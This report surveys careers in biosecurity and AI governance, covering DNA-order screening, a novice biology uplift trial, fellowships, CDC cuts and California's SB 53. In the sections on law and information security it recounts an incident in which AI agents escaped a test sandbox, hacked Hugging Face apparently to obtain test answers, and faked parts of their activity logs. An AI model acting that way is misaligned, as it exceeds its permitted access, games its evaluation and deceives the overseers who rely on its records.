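DNA synthesis companies that screen orders can check both the sequence and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. Biologists decide which sequences should cause concern, and software engineers keep the checks fast enough for ordinary customers. If a company receives 10,000 orders a month and its software flags one percent, somebody who understands biology has to review 100 of them. Lawyers determine what the company may ask a customer and whom it should tell about a refused order.

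Voluntary screening is economically fragile because a company that screens pays costs its rivals can avoid. A 2024 US framework tried to solve this by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it didn't cover buyers without federal money. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

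### What laboratory experience adds to judging claims about AI

AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could help people with no training make biological weapons. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

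These novices might not have been able to do the work by hand, because experiments can fail for reasons that written instructions omit, such as slight contamination that a beginner would not notice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested novices' laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

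The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, where they worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure, completion of the three central tasks, in advance.

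Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that chatbots lowered the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

There were signs of a modest benefit from the chatbots. In the chatbot group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single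 chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without chatbots and 40.4 percent with them, much higher than the actual rates. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, so it could not show whether a novice could complete a whole project alone. The chatbots dated from mid-2025, and developers have since released far stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer chatbots.

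The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. The advance registration and blind judging make it unlikely that the Forum's involvement affected the main result.

The trial suggests that laboratory experience is more useful for knowing what to ask about a study than for predicting its results. A biologist would know to ask who supplied the materials and whether the novices handled real cells. But the planners had consulted experts and still greatly overestimated how many people would finish. They also expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

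### Information hazards

Before Hong and colleagues published, their advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of doing so. The concern was an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will enable or cause harm. In late 2011, an American government board asked two leading journals to remove details from papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The following March it reviewed new versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper but by only 12 votes to 6 for the other, because members who had read the same text disagreed about the danger.

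People who enter biosecurity learn to consult an experienced colleague before writing about a new threat, and to describe a weakness only as precisely as their readers need. A minister deciding whether to fund better detection needs to know that current tests would miss some pathogens, but not which ones. The laboratories testing for measles, however, needed to know exactly which strain they were missing. The CDC was right to publish that, since the strain was already circulating and the laboratories had to fix their tests.

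One reason to consult others before publishing is that a single person's mistake can make dangerous information public. Suppose ten researchers independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A shared rule to consult others first makes the outcome depend less on whoever is least worried about the risk.

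Discretion also makes the field harder to learn and its claims harder to check. A commenter on *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* complained that so much of the field's knowledge is in private documents and chats that newcomers struggle to learn what specialists think. The post repeats an estimate that a few kinds of defence could remove almost 95 percent of the existential risk from biology, but it doesn't show the calculation, so an outsider can't tell whether the reasoning is sensitive or weak.

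### Degrees, field programmes and fellowships

A doctorate in a subject such as virology or epidemiology usually takes three to four years in Britain and five or more in the United States. It suits people who want to do original research. 80,000 Hours doesn't consider a doctorate necessary for scientific work in biosecurity, but suggests that a realistic chance of getting into one of the world's top 30 or so programmes is a useful sign of ability. A master's degree in public health takes one or two years and teaches epidemiology, statistics and how health systems work. Some universities also offer practical experience, such as the University of Washington's *Student Epidemic Action Leaders (SEAL) Team*, which gives epidemiology students field assignments with health departments.

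| Route | Length | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Master's in biodefence | Usually one to two years full-time | Graduates; George Mason University teaches one online |
| CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service | Two years full-time | Mostly people with doctorates or clinical licences; US citizens and permanent residents |
| Johns Hopkins Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | Ten months part-time | Graduate students and early-career professionals |
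| Brown University's fellowship for Africa | One year, up to half-time | Professionals in Africa with a graduate degree and five years' experience |

The Epidemic Intelligence Service is the best-known field epidemiology programme. Its officers investigate outbreaks, and just under half of them work outside CDC's campuses, mostly in state and local health departments. Under CDC's *Fellow Eligibility & Requirements*, a master's in public health alone does not qualify an applicant, though a licensed nurse can enter with a bachelor's degree in nursing. But only one of the 40 people selected for 2026 was a nurse, while 26 were doctoral scientists, nine were physicians and four were vets, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). About one applicant in seven got a place.

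CDC reports that around 90 percent of the programme's graduates continue in public health, and that more than a third of current state epidemiologists went through it. But the programme selects people who already want such careers, so many would probably have stayed in public health without it.

CDC also runs a two-year laboratory fellowship and, according to NC State's *Prevention Effectiveness Fellowship* (2025), a fellowship in health economics and modelling with about 20 places a year. Many other countries have their own field epidemiology programmes, which the international network TEPHINET accredits. Advanced programmes typically last two years, while basic ones train local health workers for about three months while they keep working. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control places fellows in public-health institutes across Europe for two years.

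The Johns Hopkins fellowship, one of several options in the Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*, gives people contacts and a grounding in policy while they continue studying or working. It is too short to teach a scientific discipline.

Brown University's Pandemic Center runs a fellowship for people who already have jobs. Its *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement* offered at least five fellows $30,000 each to work on a project with a partner such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention or the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention. Applicants' employers had to release them for up to half their time, which may have excluded people from the most short-staffed ministries. A $900,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation funds the wider three-year initiative. The fellows started in September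 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

### What the American cuts did to these routes

In February 2025 managers told many Epidemic Intelligence Service officers that they were about to lose their jobs, but the officers were apparently spared (CBS News, *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*). CBS News also reported that the health department later allowed CDC to hire a new class, which averted a feared halving of the programme. In October 2025 the programme was again among the groups that received dismissal notices, which an official blamed on a "miscoding error", according to MS NOW's *'CDC is over'* (2025).

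Applications fell 19 percent, from 340 for the class of 2025 to 274 for the class of 2026. The threat of dismissal is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. The programme was also shrinking long before then. Infectious Disease News (2017) reported that budget concerns had cut that year's class to 71, from 81 the year before. The class that began in July 2024, under the previous administration, had 48 officers a year later.

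CDC, which trains them, has shrunk too. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* reports that the agency's workforce was 26.7 percent smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024. By May the fall was about 28 percent, or 3,600 people, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Mother Jones' *Union* (2026) relays a staff union's claim that CDC lost a third of its workforce. That looks too high for a net loss, since the same article says the agency has 3,000 fewer people.

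For someone finishing a fellowship, hiring matters more than these totals. CDC made 95 hires between January and July 2026, about one for every six people it had laid off or put on leave, according to a union analysis (ABC News, 2026, *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*). The union also counts 98 percent of CDC's human-resources staff as gone, though the health department had planned to centralise such work. In October CDC's leaders told staff that a hiring plan was nearly ready, but employees had heard similar messages since March (Heckman, 2026, *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*).

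State health departments are the obvious alternative employers, but many of them depend on federal money. In February 2026 the administration moved to take back about $600 million in public-health grants from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota, according to HealthDay's *Trump Pulls $600M in Public Health Funds From Four States* (2026). Some of the grants paid for staff and outbreak response. The administration also proposed cutting the national wastewater monitoring system's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Congress rejected many of the deepest cuts and kept CDC's total 2026 funding at roughly $9.1 billion.

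### Does the field lack builders more than researchers?

80,000 Hours argues that biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders, managers and operations staff than AI safety does. Its reasons are that biosecurity already has ideas worth scaling up, that many of them involve manufacturing, and that health care is slow and heavily regulated, which makes people who can speed things up especially valuable. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* goes further and asks for people of any background who get things done quickly. Neither source gives figures on vacancies or applicants. Even if biosecurity needs founders, managers and operations staff more than AI safety does, it may need researchers even more.

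CDC's recent history shows how much operations matter. Congress provided the money, but Trust for America's Health found that programmes still suffered because the agency had lost staff who administer grants and give technical help. These losses are not evidence that such people are scarce, since CDC had employed them until it dismissed them or they left, and in 2026 it had limited permission and capacity to hire. The Epidemic Intelligence Service also turns away about six in seven applicants, so that career stage has too few places rather than too few candidates.

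The claim is most convincing for protective equipment. Engineers already know how to make a good respirator. The remaining work is to make millions of them cheaply, persuade someone to buy them before a pandemic, and store them where people can reach them. Early warning still has research problems that managers cannot solve, such as how to spot a rare new virus among billions of harmless fragments. It also has operational problems. SecureBio (2025) reported needing four field samplers, working most weekdays, to collect 300 to 800 nasal swabs a week.

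Experienced people who can teach may be scarcer than either group. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* calls the availability of mentors the biggest constraint on research training programmes, several of which its author has helped launch. An influx of energetic newcomers would worsen that shortage for the first few years. Employers could test the wider claim by publishing how long their research and operations posts stay vacant and how many qualified people apply for each.

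## Where do law, politics, information security and operations come in?

Much of the work of governing these risks involves no science. Lawyers write rules, legislative staff get them passed, security specialists protect AI models and laboratory data, and operations staff buy and deliver what a plan requires. Most of these skills were needed after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it was measuring how well they could do it. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

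### Law: what one definition covers

Lawyers draft definitions, work out which body has the authority to act, and settle who is liable for harm. Liability can determine whether a product reaches the public. American law, for example, shields makers of emergency vaccines from most lawsuits, because companies might otherwise refuse to supply a vaccine developed in a hurry.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, shows how much a definition can matter. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy, lists four kinds of incident:

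- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls

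Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. It covers deception only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find each of these conditions open to dispute.

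The law's exclusion for evaluations arguably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, because the words "this behavior" refer to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The non-profit METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A developer with a good argument against any one condition has grounds not to report. New York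 and Illinois copied the definition, so the same uncertainty exists in all three states.

Changing the definition would probably take another bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. OpenAI did notify the European AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against taking this as proof that the EU's rules work well, because their reporting duty also has important limits.

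Lawyers can also use more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court orders, repayment of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 times when OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

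The usual training is a law degree, which takes three years after a bachelor's degree in the United States and is often a first degree elsewhere. Graduates then learn drafting at a law firm, a regulator or a legislature's drafting office. 80,000 Hours says employers often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree, such as one in law, for senior policy posts in Washington.

### Politics: how the definition got its wording

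State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to it in *SB 1047*, their analysis for legislators. These included outside audits from 2028 and a power for a new state division to update which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to suggest an alternative.

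Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In California, a legislator's personal staff typically work out what a bill should do, often with outside groups, and the legislature's lawyers put it into legal form. SB 53 had three outside sponsors, including the youth-founded advocacy group Encode. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June, and Wiener then amended the bill to carry out their recommendations.

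Legislators narrowed the bill after industry groups objected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 such changes. The amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". That last change is a large part of why OpenAI could argue ten months later that it had no duty to report. The latest amendments were printed only the week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th.

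Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can test that claim, because the bill was vetoed. He told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

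According to 80,000 Hours, people who do this work in the US Congress often start on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee. Campaign work can lead to a staff job if the candidate wins, though party affiliation can rule someone out of some posts. In Britain, civil servants prepare most of the bills that become law and specialist government lawyers draft them, so someone who wants to shape legislation there might do better to join a ministry.

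80,000 Hours also says that American states move much faster than the federal government and that state jobs are less competitive. The evidence on speed is good. SB 53 took less than nine months, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI-related laws in 38 states over 12 months in which Congress passed no comprehensive framework. However, most of those laws concerned consumer protection and bias, and Congress could still override state laws. 80,000 Hours gives no applicant numbers to support its claim about competition.

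State agencies also need staff. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a fellowship at California's Department of Technology, running from May 2026 to June 2027 and paying $90,000 to $110,000. The fellow would advise on frontier AI safety and help write reports to the legislature. The role was for a mid-career AI expert, so a less crowded field may not have many openings for beginners.

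### Information security: protecting data and investigating intrusions

Security staff at an AI company decide who has access to a model's weights, monitor that access for anything unusual, and plan how to respond to a break-in. In biology, security staff protect patient records, unpublished research and lists of stored pathogens. They also have to stop people from altering data. In late 2020, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency. The agency later found that someone had altered some of them before leaking them online, in a way that could undermine trust in the vaccines.

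Several groups with different skills investigated the Hugging Face incident.

| Investigators | What they worked on | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own staff | Stopping the intrusion, replacing credentials, reading logs | Incident response |
| Specialists hired by Hugging Face | Investigating the breach and reviewing procedures | Digital forensics |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | Advising OpenAI | Security consulting |
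| METR and Redwood Research, AI safety non-profits | How the agents reasoned and cooperated | Analysing AI behaviour |
| The attorney general's office | Whether OpenAI had broken the law | Legal investigation |

Hugging Face's staff found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own test. They began analysing the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which takes a staff rota as well as software.

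The outside study of the agents' behaviour was small. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's report, names three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their analysis was 91 pages long, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

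This limit matters because the problem began earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the agents' behaviour back to May and concluded that alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) had failed as much as security had. For those earlier weeks, the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account. A forensic specialist can establish which machine an agent reached, but explaining why it continued takes someone who understands how training shapes a model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious incidents. METR would be an obvious candidate for this work, but the case for outside review does not depend on who does it.

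Many security specialists have a computer science degree. Others start in IT support or in a team that monitors alerts, and learn from experienced colleagues how to investigate. Professional certificates help with getting hired, but some of the best known require several years of work experience. People who analyse AI behaviour usually come from machine-learning research.

### Operations and communication

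SB 53 gave routine work to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Its staff must set up a channel for incident reports, review them, restrict access to confidential ones, and publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk to life, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, so the first official to read the warning could be a duty officer unfamiliar with basic AI terms such as "model weights".

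Operations staff in pandemic preparedness handle contracts, factories and warehouses. In 2010 the US government hired Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, to design a cheap portable ventilator for the national stockpile. A larger manufacturer, Covidien, bought Newport in 2012 and later asked to be released from the contract. The government turned to Philips in 2014, but Philips had delivered none of the ventilators when COVID-19 arrived. Officials had foreseen the shortage and paid for a design, but they might have been better prepared with a second supplier or a contract that was harder for a new owner to leave.

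Stockpiles also need continual spending. If respirators last five years, a government that wants 100 million in reserve must replace 20 million a year, even when nobody is worried about a pandemic. A good manager would try to sell the older ones to hospitals before they expire. People learn this work in purchasing, logistics or manufacturing jobs, and a policy degree seldom prepares them well for it.

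Journalists can show the public where a rule falls short. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, and reported that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. The attorney general's complaint in November gave part of the answer, citing more than 80 occasions that OpenAI had reported to his office. He could issue a subpoena, which KQED's reporters could not. Most journalists learn the job in a newsroom. KQED's reading of the evaluation exclusion suggests that those covering this field would benefit from a lawyer's advice.

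### What employers say they lack

Claims of shortages, such as of technical staff in Washington and builders in biosecurity, come mainly from organisations that recruit for the field. These claims seldom include figures that an outsider could check.

The closest thing to an independent survey concerns ordinary corporate compliance. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Only 10 of 671 said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. Needing more staff doesn't mean being unable to find them, however, and only 23.5 percent named finding qualified AI professionals as a difficulty. The report's publishers have an interest in the result, because the professional association IAPP sells training and Credo AI sells governance software.

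There appears to be no independent estimate of how many more lawyers, legislative staff, security specialists or operations managers are needed to govern catastrophic risks in either AI or biology. Academic research has not provided one. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who reported a lack of time, funding and access to participants for studies involving people, but it did not cover employers' vacancies.

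Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company has since planned better monitoring and a central team for incidents. It may have had too few security staff to read the warnings, or it may have had enough staff but nobody acted on the warnings they raised.

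## How do people get a first job in this work, and do the training programmes make a difference?

Employers who say they lack skilled staff may still turn away applicants who know their subject well. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot was helping to recruit for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then a new think tank. Many promising candidates knew a lot about AI but had never worked in policy. "It was really risky to hire those people," he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and it was often easier to hire policy people and try to teach them the basics of AI. Newcomers therefore have to make themselves a safer choice by earning a credential, showing finished work, finding somebody who will vouch for them, or joining a programme that pays for a trial period.

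### The usual routes

A policy master's degree is the slowest route and usually the most expensive. Students apply up to a year ahead, then spend one or two years on economics, statistics and writing for decision-makers. Two-year programmes leave a summer free for an internship, and many end with a project for an outside client such as a ministry. Both can matter as much as the courses, because they give the student a supervisor who has seen her work. The degree also meets a formal requirement for some posts, although such openings can disappear. The Presidential Management Fellows programme brought people with advanced degrees into American agencies from the 1970s until President Trump ended it by executive order in February 2025.

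Some policy schools now offer science graduates shorter programmes. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy created an 11-month fellowship for recent graduates with quantitative training and chose its first 15 fellows from nearly 800 applicants, according to the school's *Fifteen elite students selected inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026). Only about one in 53 applicants got in, so the fellowship is too competitive to plan a career around.

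Someone who wants to start earning sooner can apply for a junior post at a think tank, usually as a research assistant. Applicants typically send a writing sample and may then take a timed exercise, such as summarising a bill in two pages. Research assistants collect sources, check figures, draft parts of reports and organise meetings. After a year or two they have publications with their names on them and know some of the officials who came to the meetings. Many then move to a legislature or an agency, or return to university.

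Short courses mostly lead to other programmes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Zwetsloot co-founded, holds an AI policy workshop in Washington where participants meet hiring managers and hear about open roles. Many past participants later joined longer programmes run by Horizon or by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to Horizon's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Horizon also runs a part-time accelerator from September to May, which its *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes as suitable for, among others, mid-career professionals who need money and connections during a transition of 3 to 12 months. Anyone thinking of leaving a job for a course like this may want to ask how many participants went straight into paid work afterwards.

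Publishing analysis takes time but little money. The writer picks a question that an agency or committee must settle soon, reads the draft text, finds something that will not work and proposes a fix in a few pages. When an American agency invites comments on a rule, anyone can submit one and later use it as a writing sample. Getting officials to read the analysis is harder. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, was circulating a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott had already worked in the White House, and a graduate student with an equally good plan would probably not have known which staff to send it to.

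Contacts of this kind usually begin with short conversations, in which a newcomer asks someone a few years ahead how they got their post, what their office is short of, and whom else to ask. Congressional offices often hire quickly and on recommendation, so hearing about a vacancy a week early helps. That unfairly favours people who studied or have friends in the capital. Civil services that recruit through open competition, such as Britain's, reduce this advantage at entry, although a contact can still explain which posts involve AI or pandemics.

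Many people combine routes. A microbiologist finishing a doctorate might take a weekend course, submit a comment on a DNA-screening rule, use that comment as her writing sample for a fellowship, and then take a permanent job in the office where she was a fellow.

There is little evidence on how often each route works. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on 25 interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to move into the field, and seven were with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment and training. Most of the 18 professionals came forward through outreach after an earlier article on the same subject. Such interviews can show what frustrates applicants, but people who found a job quickly or gave up early had less reason to take part.

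### Inside the Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship places people who understand AI, biotechnology or another new technology in American government offices and think tanks. It is a useful case study because it covers both AI and biology, publishes its terms, and has drawn more public criticism than similar programmes.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's announcement for the 2027 group. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test followed, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Horizon did not require policy experience, but it expected strong applicants to show knowledge of a technology through a job, coursework, research, policy writing or serious independent study. Most successful applicants will start work in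 the summer of 2027, nearly a year after applying.

| Level | Usual experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under three years of full-time work, no doctorate | 6 months, at think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | At least three years of relevant work, or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years of work, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

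Fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. They can serve a second term, which is why Horizon advertises placements of up to two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

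Training takes ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works, who has influence over what, and how to write a memo, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. At eight hours a week, the training would total 80 hours, or two working weeks. That is enough to learn the basics, but the introductions and the salary probably do more to get a fellow into an office.

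Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The offices choose which fellows to take. During the placement, the host office directs and supervises the work while Horizon pays the salary. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. One fellow in the first group helped run the US health department's programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

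Horizon says nearly all its fellows find a host, but this is less impressive given that the host gets a trained full-time worker without paying her. A better test of how much an office values a fellow is whether it hires her once it has to pay. Some offices do, including the Senate Commerce Committee, which hired its Horizon fellow permanently.

Most of the Horizon fellowship's money has come from one source. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, developed the fellowship in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million, almost 99 percent of the grants listed for that year on Grantable's grants database page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The list may omit gifts from individuals,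 so the true share could be lower.

The programme has grown quickly. *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026, the largest group so far.

### How other fellowships compare

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973. TechCongress, a much smaller programme, places technologists in Congress. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, takes people who want to try research. The European Commission's Blue Book scheme trains graduates in its departments.

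| Programme | Whom it takes | Length and place | Recent size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | People who know a new technology, from students to senior staff | 6 or 12 months, renewable; agencies, Congress, think tanks | 35 in 2026 | Horizon, mostly from philanthropic grants |
| AAAS | Scientists with doctorates; experienced engineers with master's degrees | One year, sometimes more; mostly federal agencies | 148 in 2025–26 | AAAS, scientific societies, foundations and others |
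| TechCongress | Technologists with at least two years' experience | 10 or 12 months; Congress | 14 in 2025 | TechCongress, from grants |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | People starting research on AI governance, from any country | Three months; the centre itself | Small groups | The centre, from philanthropic grants |
| Blue Book traineeship | Graduates, mainly EU citizens | Five months; European Commission | Well over 1,000 a year | EU budget |

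AAAS offers by far the most places of the three American programmes, but few of them are mainly about AI. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) reports 102 fellows in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, six of whom belong to an AI group. Another six went to non-profits, companies and think tanks under a pilot scheme. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) shows that AAAS offered both the AI group and the outside placements again for 2026–27. Scientific societies sponsor some of the congressional fellows. One of them, the American Geophysical Union (AGU), says its fellow attends a two-week full-time orientation, then interviews with congressional offices and chooses among their offers, much as Horizon's fellows do.

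TechCongress focuses on legislation, and says its fellows help to write bills, prepare hearings and build coalitions. Early-career fellows receive $6,125 a month for ten months, or $61,250 in all, and senior fellows receive $96,720 for a year (TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). Someone with five years' experience could earn far more at Horizon. Like Horizon, TechCongress does not ask for government experience (TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). TechCongress (2025) aimed to recruit 20 people for 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists placements that include the office of a Republican congressman from Tennessee and the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee.

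Participants at the Centre for the Governance of AI produce a piece of research instead of gaining experience in a government office. The three-month stay suits someone who is unsure about a research career and wants to try it before starting a doctorate. The Blue Book scheme is the most general of the five. A trainee might work on AI regulation, health emergencies or fisheries, and may have little say in which. Biologists can also apply for outbreak-investigation and biosecurity fellowships, which teach skills that none of these five programmes offers.

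Horizon also funds its American counterparts. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, along with $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists. An applicant who wants to avoid Horizon's donors would have to ask each programme who pays for the place she is offered.

### What the outcome figures can show

In 2025 Horizon reported that all its alumni had gone into policy posts or graduate study (Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*). A year later it reported that over 90 percent had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. This doesn't prove that results got worse, because the first figure included graduate students and the second apparently did not. Horizon did not say in either announcement how long after the fellowship it checked.

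The percentage of fellows who take policy jobs does not show how much difference the fellowship makes, because some of them would have entered policy anyway. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 90 of them take policy jobs, so the published figure is 90 percent. If 60 of the 100 would have entered policy without the fellowship, it has added 30 people. If 85 would have, it has added five.

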